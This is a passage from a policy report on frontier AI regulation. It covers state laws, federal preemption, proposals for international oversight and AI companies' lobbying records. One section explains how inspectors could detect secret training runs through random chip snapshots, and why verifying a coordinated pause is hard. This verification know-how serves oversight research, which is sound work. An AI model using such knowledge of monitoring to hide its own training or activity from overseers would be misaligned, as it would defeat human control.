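With one regulator, the chance would be 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 52%. So the extra regulators help a lot, but adding more could never bring the risk below 20%. That would take other sources of information, such as the auditors in Illinois or employees who report a danger. California and Illinois protect those employees, but New York's law does not.

The insurance works better if regulators share the information they receive. New York may pass incident reports to "other governmental entities", which could include other states. Illinois names only its own institutions and the federal government as recipients.

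### Shared evidence and common standards

Mutual recognition would let governments keep the benefits of separate laws without making companies repeat tests. Regulators can agree on evidence more easily than on judgments. For example, the AI Office and a Japanese regulator might use the same test results and still disagree about whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* asks evaluators to disclose much the same details as the summaries Christoph proposed for the AI Office. It also asks them to disclose the tools and other resources the tested system had. OpenAI helped found the Appia Foundation to turn international standards into criteria that outside assessors can apply. OpenAI hopes institutions in different countries will then trust each other's work.

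All four regimes already allow for common standards. Each state requires a developer's framework to explain how it takes national and international standards into account. Under the Code, signatories may be able to rely on international standards that cover its provisions. If developers, governments and outside experts agreed on one good method for testing whether a model helps with biological weapons, a company could use the results under all four regimes without any legislature changing its law. The drawback is that developers would help write the standard their own models have to meet.

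### Counting one regime as another

A legislature can go further and treat compliance with one regime as compliance with another. In August 2025, while SB 53 was still before the legislature, OpenAI proposed to Newsom that California treat developers as complying with state requirements if they signed the EU Code or made a safety agreement with a relevant US federal agency.

The company had fought parts of the AI Act, so it was remarkable that it proposed treating a European document as good enough for California. The proposal was also reasonable. CSET judged that the Code's safety chapter went far beyond industry practice, while SB 53 mainly requires disclosure, so a developer that actually follows the Code should find California's duties fairly easy to meet.

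But under the proposal, a company could have signed the Code without following it, and the AI Office could not punish anyone until a year later. Californians would also have lost the right to read a company's framework, since under the Code that information mostly goes to regulators. The federal alternative was weaker still, because developers' agreements with the government's testing centre were voluntary. A company could have replaced a binding state law with a contract it had helped to negotiate.

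California did not accept the European route, but its law allows a federal one. Under New York's version, state officials may designate a federal rule on incident reporting that is at least roughly as strict as their own. A developer can then follow that rule instead, but it must send New York a copy of every report, and breaking the federal rule counts as breaking state law. If the federal rule becomes too weak, New York must withdraw the designation.

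Illinois would accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its whole law, not just its incident reporting rules. Under the final text from the Illinois General Assembly, the federal standard must also require independent audits that are substantially equivalent or stricter. Neither New York nor Illinois counts compliance with European law toward its own requirements, and under both states' laws, the duties apply in addition to any others.

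Another Illinois bill would have recognised EU rules while requiring much less of developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced that February as SB 3444, would protect developers from liability for critical harms that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, they would have to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, or agree to be bound by the EU's safety requirements. Harmonisation can therefore reduce a company's total obligations even when it adopts a strict foreign rule.

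### Reverse federalism

OpenAI's larger plan starts with the states. Normally Congress sets a national standard and the states work within it. In what Lehane calls "reverse federalism", states pass matching laws until these amount to a national standard, which Congress then writes into federal law. The United States would use that law as the basis for an international framework.

The early stages have gone well. Newsom presented SB 53 as a model for other states while there was no comprehensive federal framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and New York and Illinois followed it. As Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains, the laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, which means practically every major frontier developer in the world. In June 2026, Representatives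 Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft federal bill that CSIS thinks follows the same template.

### Whether the stricter rule wins

When two laws differ, legislators can harmonise them by adopting the stricter rule, the weaker one or something in between. Anyone who objects only to inconsistency should be willing to accept the stricter rule, since that removes the inconsistency just as well.

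New York's revision kept the 72-hour deadline, which is much stricter than California's, but loosened other provisions. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, it cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, so a first violation now costs a developer at most $1 million instead of $10 million, and each later one at most $3 million instead of $30 million. CSIS adds that the final version dropped an earlier version's ban on developers releasing high-risk models in New York.

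A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than an hour. The AI Act's maximum fine for a company of that size is 300 times that amount. A company that wanted one rule for both sides of the Atlantic and didn't care how strict it was would be content with the European penalty.

OpenAI accepts the stricter rule on some subjects. It supports independent audits, which only Illinois requires, and calls for security duties that go beyond describing existing practices. On penalties, it asks for meaningful accountability without naming a sum. It prefers the weaker rule on releases, since its blueprint would not let the federal testing centre block a model. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a federal regime modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. The Institute for Security and Technology calls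 this "a sharply different answer" from OpenAI's.

Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* that the plan could be the basis of an acceptable deal, but he feared that it would lose strength at every stage because state laws are already compromises and Congress would compromise again. He wanted a federal law stricter than all three state laws combined before anyone gave up the states' power to legislate. He also doubted that million-dollar fines would force compliance and worried that federal officials might enforce the law selectively or not at all.

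### Preemption and what it would leave

Federal preemption can set a floor, which states may exceed, or a ceiling, which they may not. Only a ceiling guarantees a single national rule, but it also ends the state experiments that reverse federalism depends on. If Congress had imposed a ceiling in early 2026 based on California's and New York's laws, Illinois could not have required audits, which Lehane now lists among the essential elements of a national standard.

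How much state law Congress overrides also matters. It could override only state rules on frameworks, incident reports and audits, once it had its own versions. Or it could override every state law about frontier risks, including duties with no federal equivalent. Mowshowitz thought the narrow override might be acceptable, but that the broad one would give up a great deal in exchange for some transparency, because Congress might never return to the subject.

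OpenAI's public policy agenda (2026) supports preempting state laws on the same frontier risks "with a comprehensive federal framework in place". That condition separates it from proposals to remove state laws before a federal framework exists. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI legislation and dropped it. That December, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. The Obernolte and Trahan draft instead combines federal duties with a three-year preemption of state laws on AI development.

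Even a federal framework can leave a period without working rules if it preempts state laws before its own duties can take their place. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that Congress can displace state laws as soon as a bill takes effect, while the new federal duties would need test methods, definitions and qualified assessors that do not yet exist. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later officials still had not settled which incidents companies must report. A similar delay for AI would outlast a three-year preemption. Congress could avoid this by letting each state duty lapse only when a working federal duty replaces it, much as Illinois already does with its equivalence clause.

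Preempting state laws without setting a federal standard would leave the United States with companies' own safety policies, general laws such as those on fraud and negligence, and voluntary testing. The White House's June 2026 order lets companies give the government early access to their models but does not require them to. American developers would still have to follow the AI Act in Europe, so the EU's AI Office would become the most powerful regulator of American frontier models.

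## What international oversight is on offer

No international body has authority over frontier models, so a company that prefers global oversight to European law is favouring a system that governments have not yet created. Researchers have proposed several designs, and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed their own in June and July 2026. The designs differ mainly in whom they would bind and who would check compliance.

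### Designs from researchers

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) that an international organisation certify countries instead of companies. Each country would regulate its own developers, and the organisation would check that the country's rules and enforcement met a common standard. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries AI chips. A government could stay out, but its companies would lose customers. Governments may find certification easier to accept than foreign inspectors in their laboratories. The proposal also fits well with regional law, since the EU could apply for certification on the basis of the AI Act.

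An inspectorate would examine developers or their data centres directly. Its hardest job would be to find out whether a company had trained a model in secret. Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist then at Harvard, worked out a method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they were processing, and developers would keep records of every large training run. Inspectors would then pick chips at random and check that the snapshots matched the records. If a secret run occupies 1% of the chips at a large site, the chance of catching it with n random checks is about:

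1 − 0.99^n

With 300 checks the chance is 95%, whether the site has 10,000 chips or a million. But random checks work only at sites the inspectors know about, so Shavit's method also requires governments to track who buys the chips.

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues also depends on tracking chips. It would cap training compute and require countries to gather their AI chips at declared sites where inspectors could monitor them. It would also restrict research into more efficient training, because better methods would let a developer build a dangerous model while staying under the cap. It is the only one of these designs meant to stop progress at the frontier, and it would require the most from governments.

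### From an inspectorate to a forum

In February 2026, Altman was still comparing his preferred body to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear inspectorate. Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* quotes him telling a summit in India that the world may need "something like an IAEA" that can respond rapidly when circumstances change.

In June, OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote about slowing down. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), said that an international organisation should make it possible for the world to slow frontier development together when necessary. They did not say who would decide, what would trigger the decision, or what would happen to a developer that refused. In the same post, they listed an automated AI researcher as the first of OpenAI's three main goals. They thought AI systems might be doing a significant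 fraction of the company's research by March 2028.

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that the company would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on each other. They would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

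Favaro and Clark thought that even detecting a violation would be much harder than with other technologies, because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos. In the earlier example, 10,000 chips reach 10^25 FLOP in about a month. At an assumed 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, they would draw 14 megawatts, which is unremarkable for a data centre. Satellite images could show the building, but not whether the chips were being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* argues that Anthropic still understated the barriers to control.

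The emphasis then moved from inspection to standards. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reports that AI executives and heads of government discussed Altman's idea for an international forum at the G7 summit on 17 June. Two weeks later, Altman wrote in the Financial Times that the forum would set standards, analyse capabilities and risks, and make AI available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules" (quoted by SiliconANGLE). He still cited the IAEA as a model, along with international financial standards and aviation safety rules. He also wrote that the forum could govern the laboratories and guard against unsafe racing, but he left enforcement open.

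In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed starting with a national body instead. The United States would create a standards organisation modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded regulator that supervises American stockbrokers under a federal agency. The new body would identify frontier models by their scores on a regularly updated set of benchmarks. At first, developers would voluntarily share these models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the American market, wherever their developers were based. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among frontier laboratories. Hassabis hoped that other countries would build on this to create shared standards. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he said he wanted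 the body operating before the end of the year.

OpenAI's next proposal, on 21 September, was weaker. *OpenAI asks the US to lead global standards for self-improving AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted standards for measuring how much AI research happens without people, deciding when a person must step in, and classifying incidents. OpenAI said these "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements". Each government would decide whether to put them into law.

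| Proposal | Who would have to comply | Who would check | Power to slow or block development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues, 2023 | Countries | An international organisation | Indirect, through lost trade |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | Countries and all developers in them | Inspectors at declared chip sites | Bans training above a cap |
| OpenAI, early June 2026 | Not specified | Not specified | Coordinated slowing |
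| Anthropic, June 2026 | Developers at or near the frontier, if they agree | The developers, with tools that don't exist yet | A temporary pause |
| Altman, July 2026 | Countries and companies that want access | Not specified | Could withhold technology |
| Hassabis, July 2026 | Frontier developers selling in the United States | A US standards body | Could eventually keep a model off the US market or coordinate a slowdown |
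| OpenAI, late September 2026 | Nobody, until a government adopts the standards | National governments | None of its own |

In 2023 OpenAI had imagined an authority that could restrict deployment. The September version would have no power over OpenAI unless a government gave it some. A respectable reason for the change is that governments might agree on standards within a year or two, while an inspectorate could take a decade. Standards would also help a later inspectorate, which would need an agreed way to measure what it was inspecting. But the weaker design also suits the company better. Only twelve days earlier, Lehane had called for international approaches to deciding "when and how development should slow or stop", but standards can only describe when that should happen, not enforce it.

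### Why countries would join

Altman's offer of access resembles the bargain behind nuclear inspections. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries agreed to forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspectors in return for promised access to peaceful nuclear technology. A forum that controlled access to the best AI models could make a similar offer.

The offer appeals most to countries that matter least for frontier safety. To use invented figures, a country with no frontier developer will join if access to leading models is worth €20 billion a year to it and following the forum's rules costs it €1 billion. A country with strong laboratories of its own will stay out if it values access at only €3 billion and the rules could cost it €10 billion by slowing those laboratories. China is plainly closer to the second case. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI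 safety* raises a similar doubt about Hassabis's plan, since it is unclear why China would heed an American standards body.

OpenAI has not settled whether China should belong. In May, Lehane said the company would support a global body with China as a member. In September, it suggested building on the safety institutes of ten countries, not including China. According to PYMNTS, the coalition that leaders discussed around the G7 would exclude China and supervise access to the most powerful models, as "a kind of NATO for AI". Such a coalition could keep dangerous models away from terrorists, but it could not deliver the mutual slowdown that Anthropic described, because China, the main rival, would not be a member.

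Withholding access is also a poor way to discipline developers, because they supply the technology. The forum could cut off a misbehaving customer, but it would need some other power over a misbehaving developer. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends that governments accept the companies' proposal, provided that governments and civil society help set the standards and the standards are enforceable.

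### What governments have agreed so far

Governments have held AI summits since November 2023, when 28 countries, including the United States and China, met at Bletchley Park in England and acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. In Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit. In Paris in 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the closing statement. None of these documents is legally binding. The Seoul meeting also led to a network of national safety institutes, which have compared test methods and run joint tests but have no authority over developers in other countries.

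In 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a binding treaty on AI for signature. It requires countries that ratify it to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI is used, and to report on how they do so. But it creates no body to inspect frontier models, and each country can choose how to apply its principles to private companies.

The United Nations has a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. The second meeting is set for May 2027, according to United Nations in India's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. The panel supplies evidence and the dialogue lets every country state its views, but neither regulates anyone. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* notes that China wants to build an alternative structure, so governments may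 have two candidates to choose from by the time they want a global regulator.

On 23 September, France convened a high-level meeting of the UN Security Council. It was the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026), although the Council had formally discussed AI as early as July 2023 (Security Council Report, *September 2025 Monthly Forecast*, 2025). Yoshua Bengio, the UN panel's co-chair, asked for licensing of frontier AI (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026). Altman wanted common standards so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. Amodei proposed evaluation and verification systems, as well as narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological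 weapons (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026).

The governments were further apart than the companies. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026) summarises their speeches. France's foreign minister wanted countries to write rules together within the UN. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied for the United States that rapid progress was no reason to pause. Russia's representative thought that each state should decide its own controls, and that any dialogue should be between governments and proceed by consensus. The Security Council can bind every UN member, but the United States, Russia and China can each veto its resolutions.

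The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI. A week later, on 29 September, he and the heads of several technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes as mainly self-regulation. The Accord is American and voluntary, but its deadlines are tighter than any in the international texts. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported on 3 December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

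The US has also been talking to China. In September, *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* (Ruberry, 2026) described tentative contacts that included a possible hotline. Later that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. The US Treasury secretary said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

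Also in November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Google's absence is awkward for Hassabis, who had asked for shared international standards four months earlier, although the company may have had other reasons not to sign.

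Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight. He was speaking at the close of an AI safety summit in Barbados (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). He suggested that countries start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). The next day he told the Security Council that accountability must also reach the companies that build AI, as it had in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). Guterres cannot compel anyone to meet the deadline, and his term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to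 pursue the framework.

| Initiative | Does it bind? | Does anyone verify compliance? | Does it set a deadline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits since 2023 | No | No | One, for companies' safety frameworks in 2025 |
| Network of safety institutes | No | Joint tests, without powers over developers | No |
| Council of Europe treaty | Countries that ratify it | Countries report on themselves | For those reports |
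| UN panel and dialogue | No | No | Only dates for meetings |
| Security Council session | No | No | No |
| White House Accord | No | Outside auditors | December 2026 and January 2027 |
| US–China talks | No | No | No |
| Paris Call | No | Outside testing "where appropriate" | No |
| Guterres's appeal | No | He asks for independent oversight | Within a year, but he cannot enforce it |

### The case against both levels

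Some people oppose both regional and global rules, so they can't be accused of supporting one to avoid the other. The Trump administration is the most powerful of them. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) quotes Trump saying that the United States is far ahead of China and everyone else, and that he won't stifle something bigger than the Industrial Revolution. The Brussels Times counts the heads of Nvidia and Meta among those who want to move ahead at full speed.

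Competition is no reason to reject a slowdown that includes every capable rival and that each of them can verify. This is the only kind Anthropic said it would expect to join. Someone who thinks verification is impossible can still reject the idea, but that objection is about whether a treaty is feasible, and better inspection methods would weaken it.

Another objection is that controls on AI concentrate power. Willison (2026) reposted a version by the programmer Jeremy Howard, who would rather open up AI's ability to improve itself than slow it down. As a test for companies that say they want a slowdown, Howard suggested that the laboratory with the best model should stop using it for frontier research, while everyone else gets access to it. He argued that the frontier then couldn't advance and no company would gain an unfair lead. He accused Anthropic of doing the opposite by keeping its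 best model for its own research.

Howard's proposal would not stop the most advanced models from improving. A rival with enough chips could use the leading model to build a better one, and the laboratory it overtook could then do the same. His worry about power is harder to dismiss. Any body able to halt a training run anywhere would be very powerful, and a forum led by one government and advised by three companies would add to the influence of all four. But leaving AI unregulated doesn't disperse power either, because only a few companies can afford the largest training runs.

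The administration's position is also less absolute than Trump's speech. The administration asked companies to hire auditors, opened a channel to China for incidents, and, according to Hassabis, responded very positively to his plan for a standards body. It seems to object mostly to foreigners having authority over American companies.

### How likely a binding regime is

A global limit on frontier development needs at least the American and Chinese governments to agree, and needs inspections that both trust. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the United States accepts binding limits by the end of 2029, a 50% chance that China then joins, and a 40% chance that the two agree on inspections that work. The chance of all three is:

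0.25 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.05

These probabilities are guesses, and the first may be too high. An American president who wanted a formal treaty would need the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, and the current president has publicly rejected the idea. But even much higher estimates give a low result, because every condition has to hold. For example, probabilities of 80%, 80% and 60% give a combined chance of about 38%.

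By the earlier calculation, at 5%, the worry that a regional rule will crowd out a global regime can justify opposing the rule only if the rule is worth less than a twentieth as much as the regime.

Past agreements took more time than the companies expect to have. President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in 1953 and the IAEA opened in 1957, but most countries accepted inspections of all their nuclear material only in the 1970s or later. Favaro and Clark cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles as proof that verification can work, but they say such regimes took decades to build and that "we don't have that long".

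A narrow agreement is much more likely. The United States and China both have reason to keep AI from helping terrorists make a pathogen, and neither would have to slow its AI laboratories to do so. Verification is again the weak point. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous weapons programme after joining it. A ban on using AI to make biological weapons would do little without some way to test models and monitor how people use them.

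A serious accident or a cheap, reliable way to monitor chips could change these odds quickly, but a government cannot plan on either.

### What the companies have offered

Before a treaty exists, a company that wants international oversight can help with verification, pay for it, or accept limits on its own models.

Favaro and Clark said Anthropic's research institute would help build the verification systems needed for a credible pause and organise discussions with governments and other developers. OpenAI has offered to help standardise tests and incident reports. Hassabis would give a US body up to 30 days with each frontier model and eventually let it write secret tests that developers couldn't train for. These offers are useful, but none would let foreign inspectors enter a company's data centres or install monitoring on its chips, which a verified pause would require.

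Hassabis made the clearest offer of money. He said that funding for the standards body would have to be substantial, to pay for expert staff and large-scale testing, and should probably come mostly from industry. Industry could afford this. Four companies with revenue of €10 billion each could match the IAEA's regular budget, roughly €400 million a year, by paying 1% of their revenue. But a regulator funded this way could become dependent on the companies it tests. FINRA limits this problem because a federal agency oversees it and most brokers cannot do business without joining. A voluntary AI body would have neither protection at first, so a company that disliked its findings could leave and stop funding it.

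The companies have been most cautious about authority. Altman told the Security Council that companies should not train a model without a strong case that it will stay under human control, and that OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again. Amodei made a similar promise. In both cases the company would decide when to slow down. ABC News noted that both companies had released new models within about a week of calling for the industry to "pace the frontier". They had promised to slow down only if they saw a threat, so the releases didn't break either promise, but outsiders can't tell whether the companies looked hard enough for threats.

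The companies' substantive offers of authority are to the United States. Hassabis would eventually let an American body keep a model off the American market, and Anthropic's aviation-style proposal from June would let the US government block a release. None of the companies' 2026 proposals would give an international body comparable power, except through the slowdown that OpenAI and Anthropic describe in principle. The EU's AI Office can already demand a model's weights and restrict its sale across 27 countries. That is more power over a frontier model than the companies have specifically offered any international body since 2023.

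## What companies did when binding rules were proposed

A binding rule that covers only frontier models is the best test of a company that asks for international oversight, because the company has no reason to object to the rule's scope. If it opposes the rule, it has to say whether it objects to the government that made it or to a particular clause. European and American legislators have proposed several such rules since 2023.

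### OpenAI's 2022 white paper

The best-known lobbying documents predate those proposals. In September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI sent EU officials a seven-page white paper on the draft AI Act. Perrigo published it in June 2023. The table compares three of OpenAI's requests with what legislators did next.

| OpenAI's request | What followed |
|---|---|
| Don't treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default | The European Parliament's text of June 2023 gave foundation models a separate, shorter list of duties |
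| Drop an amendment that would make a system high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work | The Parliament's text left the amendment out |
| Exempt minor uses in hiring and education, such as drafting job descriptions, or exam questions that a person then checks | Legislators added an exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions |

OpenAI also wanted providers to be able to update a system for safety reasons without waiting for a long official assessment. This was sensible, because a provider that finds a dangerous flaw should fix it quickly.

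The white paper proposed relying on the Act's labelling rules instead of the amendment on human-like output. Leufer told Perrigo that the exemption for assistance "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". But Google and Microsoft had also lobbied to exempt general-purpose systems from the strictest duties, so the documents can't show how much of the change was due to OpenAI.

None of these requests contradicts support for frontier oversight, because the rules covered both weak and strong models. OpenAI also told Perrigo that it had supported the separate category for foundation models. One passage is harder to reconcile with support for oversight. It describes the company's own safeguards as "industry-leading" and seems to suggest that they should be enough to keep its systems out of the high-risk category. Leufer summarised this as "trust us to self-regulate". A company could use that argument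 against any binding rule, including one limited to frontier models.

### The fight over foundation models in 2023

The EU's first proposal to single out frontier models came in October 2023, when Spain, which was chairing the talks between member states, suggested extra duties for only the most capable foundation models. Microsoft had asked for that kind of limit. Google asked negotiators to reject the special tier, which the argument from scope cannot explain.

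In November, France, Germany and Italy tried to remove all binding duties on foundation models. Mistral had lobbied the French government for this, with help from its adviser Cédric O, a former French digital minister. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also publicly argued against regulating foundation models. Negotiators still agreed on the systemic-risk tier in December.

Mistral's supporters had said strict rules would hurt a European champion. In February 2024, weeks after EU governments approved the text, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which also made a small investment. Some members of the European Parliament felt misled. But the two companies had asked for different things during the negotiations, so Mistral probably wasn't lobbying for Microsoft.

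OpenAI and Anthropic had talked more than most companies about the dangers of frontier models, yet neither is known to have publicly defended the tier when three governments tried to delete it. This is weak evidence that they didn't support binding frontier rules, because companies also lobby in private, but speaking up would have been an easy way to show support.

### California's SB 1047

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train, plus expensive modified versions of them. Developers would have had to follow a written safety protocol, be able to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that broke the rules. The bill was milder than what Altman had requested from the US Senate a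 year earlier because it did not require licenses.

OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 on 21 August 2024, a week before the legislature's final votes. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, wrote in a letter that the federal government should handle AI risks that affect national security, and that the bill could drive engineers and companies out of California. Scott Wiener, the state senator who introduced the bill, answered that the letter did not criticise a single provision. He agreed that Congress would ideally deal with the matter, but pointed out that it hadn't.

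Kwon also argued that AI should be regulated at a higher level, but he meant the federal government rather than an international body. His argument had the same weakness, because no federal law was close to passing. OpenAI endorsed three Senate bills that summer, including one that would have established the government's AI testing institute in law, but none would have required developers to do any testing.

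Google and Meta also opposed the bill. Meta argued that a developer that publishes its model's weights can't control what other people do with them, so the threat of liability would discourage open release. This is a real problem for open developers, but the lack of control is also a reason to worry about publishing the weights of a very dangerous model.

Elon Musk, the owner of xAI, called the decision "a tough call" but supported the bill two days before the State Assembly passed it. He was suing OpenAI at the time and may have liked how his position contrasted with OpenAI's. But the bill would also have bound xAI, which was preparing to train a model large enough to be covered.

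In July, Anthropic asked for large changes to the bill, including removing the state's power to enforce safety standards before any harm had occurred. The legislature accepted many of its amendments, and on 21 August Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

Amodei gave his own account in a December 2026 post, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 printed in translation in *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车* (2026). He writes that all the large companies loathed the bill and that it would almost certainly fail unless at least one of them became neutral. He spent hours a day on it for several weeks, drafting alternative versions and writing most of the letter that proposed amendments. He also tried to persuade other companies to soften their opposition, but they decided even the amended bill was too strict. He phoned Newsom to repeat Anthropic's position, and recalls that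 one investor made a "mafia-style" threat to get Anthropic to oppose the bill outright.

This is Amodei's own description of his motives, but it fits the public record. A company that only wanted to look responsible could have stayed silent. But his amendments weakened a bill that Newsom then vetoed, so safety advocates gave up stronger enforcement and got no law in return. Amodei thinks the advocates had misjudged the politics and that the original bill never had a chance of becoming law, though nobody can test that now.

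The companies' positions didn't always match those of their staff. More than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI asked Newsom to sign the bill.

### Rules that took effect

The EU's Code of Practice came out on 10 July 2025. Mistral and OpenAI announced within a day or so that they would sign, and OpenAI says it was the first US company to do so. Anthropic, Microsoft and Google followed by the start of August. Google complained that the Code could slow approvals and expose trade secrets. Mistral had asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act a week before it agreed to sign.

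Meta refused. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised the copyright rules as overreach. Of all the companies' responses, this one follows the argument from scope most exactly: it accepted the duties for frontier models and rejected the rest.

Signing the Code is moderate evidence of support for the Act at best. The Act's duties were about to become binding whether or not a company signed, and signatories could expect smoother dealings with the AI Office. A company that disliked the law could still have signed because the Code was the easiest way to comply.

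Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's next attempt, on 8 September 2025, five days before the legislature finished voting. It was the first major developer to do so. In August, OpenAI had asked for its European or federal commitments to count as compliance. OpenAI and Meta both praised the law after Newsom signed it. Amodei says that Anthropic had earlier written a stronger draft, which contributed to the bill, but that the bill's author had to compromise until at least one other large AI company was neutral.

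A dispute from that summer makes OpenAI's conduct look worse. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said that OpenAI had subpoenaed his private messages about SB 53 while the bill was pending. OpenAI replied that it wanted to know who was funding Encode, which had supported Musk's side in his lawsuit against the company. Encode's funding could be relevant to that lawsuit, but Calvin's messages about a state bill seem less relevant.

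Support for New York's RAISE Act also came late. In June 2025, after the legislature passed the original version, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said it was too broad and worried about its fines for smaller companies. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the act when Governor Hochul signed it that December, after securing an agreement to bring it closer to California's law.

Both companies acted earlier on Illinois's SB 315. OpenAI listed it among the laws it supported on 3 June 2026, a month before it was signed, and Amodei claims that Anthropic was crucial in getting it passed. He also says that SB 53 made it possible to promote stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. His account supports the idea that a modest regional law can lead to stricter ones elsewhere.

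OpenAI also backed the other Illinois bill, SB 3444, which would have protected developers from liability for many critical harms. A company can accept audits and still want protection from lawsuits, but it needs that protection less if it expects its safeguards to work.

### The record in one table

The table gives the main public positions of seven companies. A company missing from a row took no well-documented position of its own on that measure, though trade groups may have lobbied on its behalf.

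| Measure | Supported | Sought changes | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties for only the most capable foundation models, agreed in December 2023 | Microsoft (October 2023) | | Google (October 2023); Mistral (November 2023) |
| SB 1047, vetoed in September 2024 | Anthropic, cautiously, and Musk of xAI (August 2024) | Anthropic (July 2024) | Google and Meta (summer 2024); OpenAI (August 2024) |
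| EU Code's safety chapter, published in July 2025 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI (July and August 2025) | | Meta (July 2025) |
| SB 53, signed in September 2025 | Anthropic (before the final vote); OpenAI and Meta (after the signing) | OpenAI (August 2025) | |
| RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 | OpenAI and Anthropic (December 2025) | Anthropic (June 2025) | |
| SB 315, signed in July 2026 | OpenAI (by June 2026); Anthropic (before passage, by its own account) | | |
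| Federal frontier bills, 2026 | | OpenAI (June 2026) and Anthropic (by September 2026), each with its own text | OpenAI, to any approval requirement (June 2026) |

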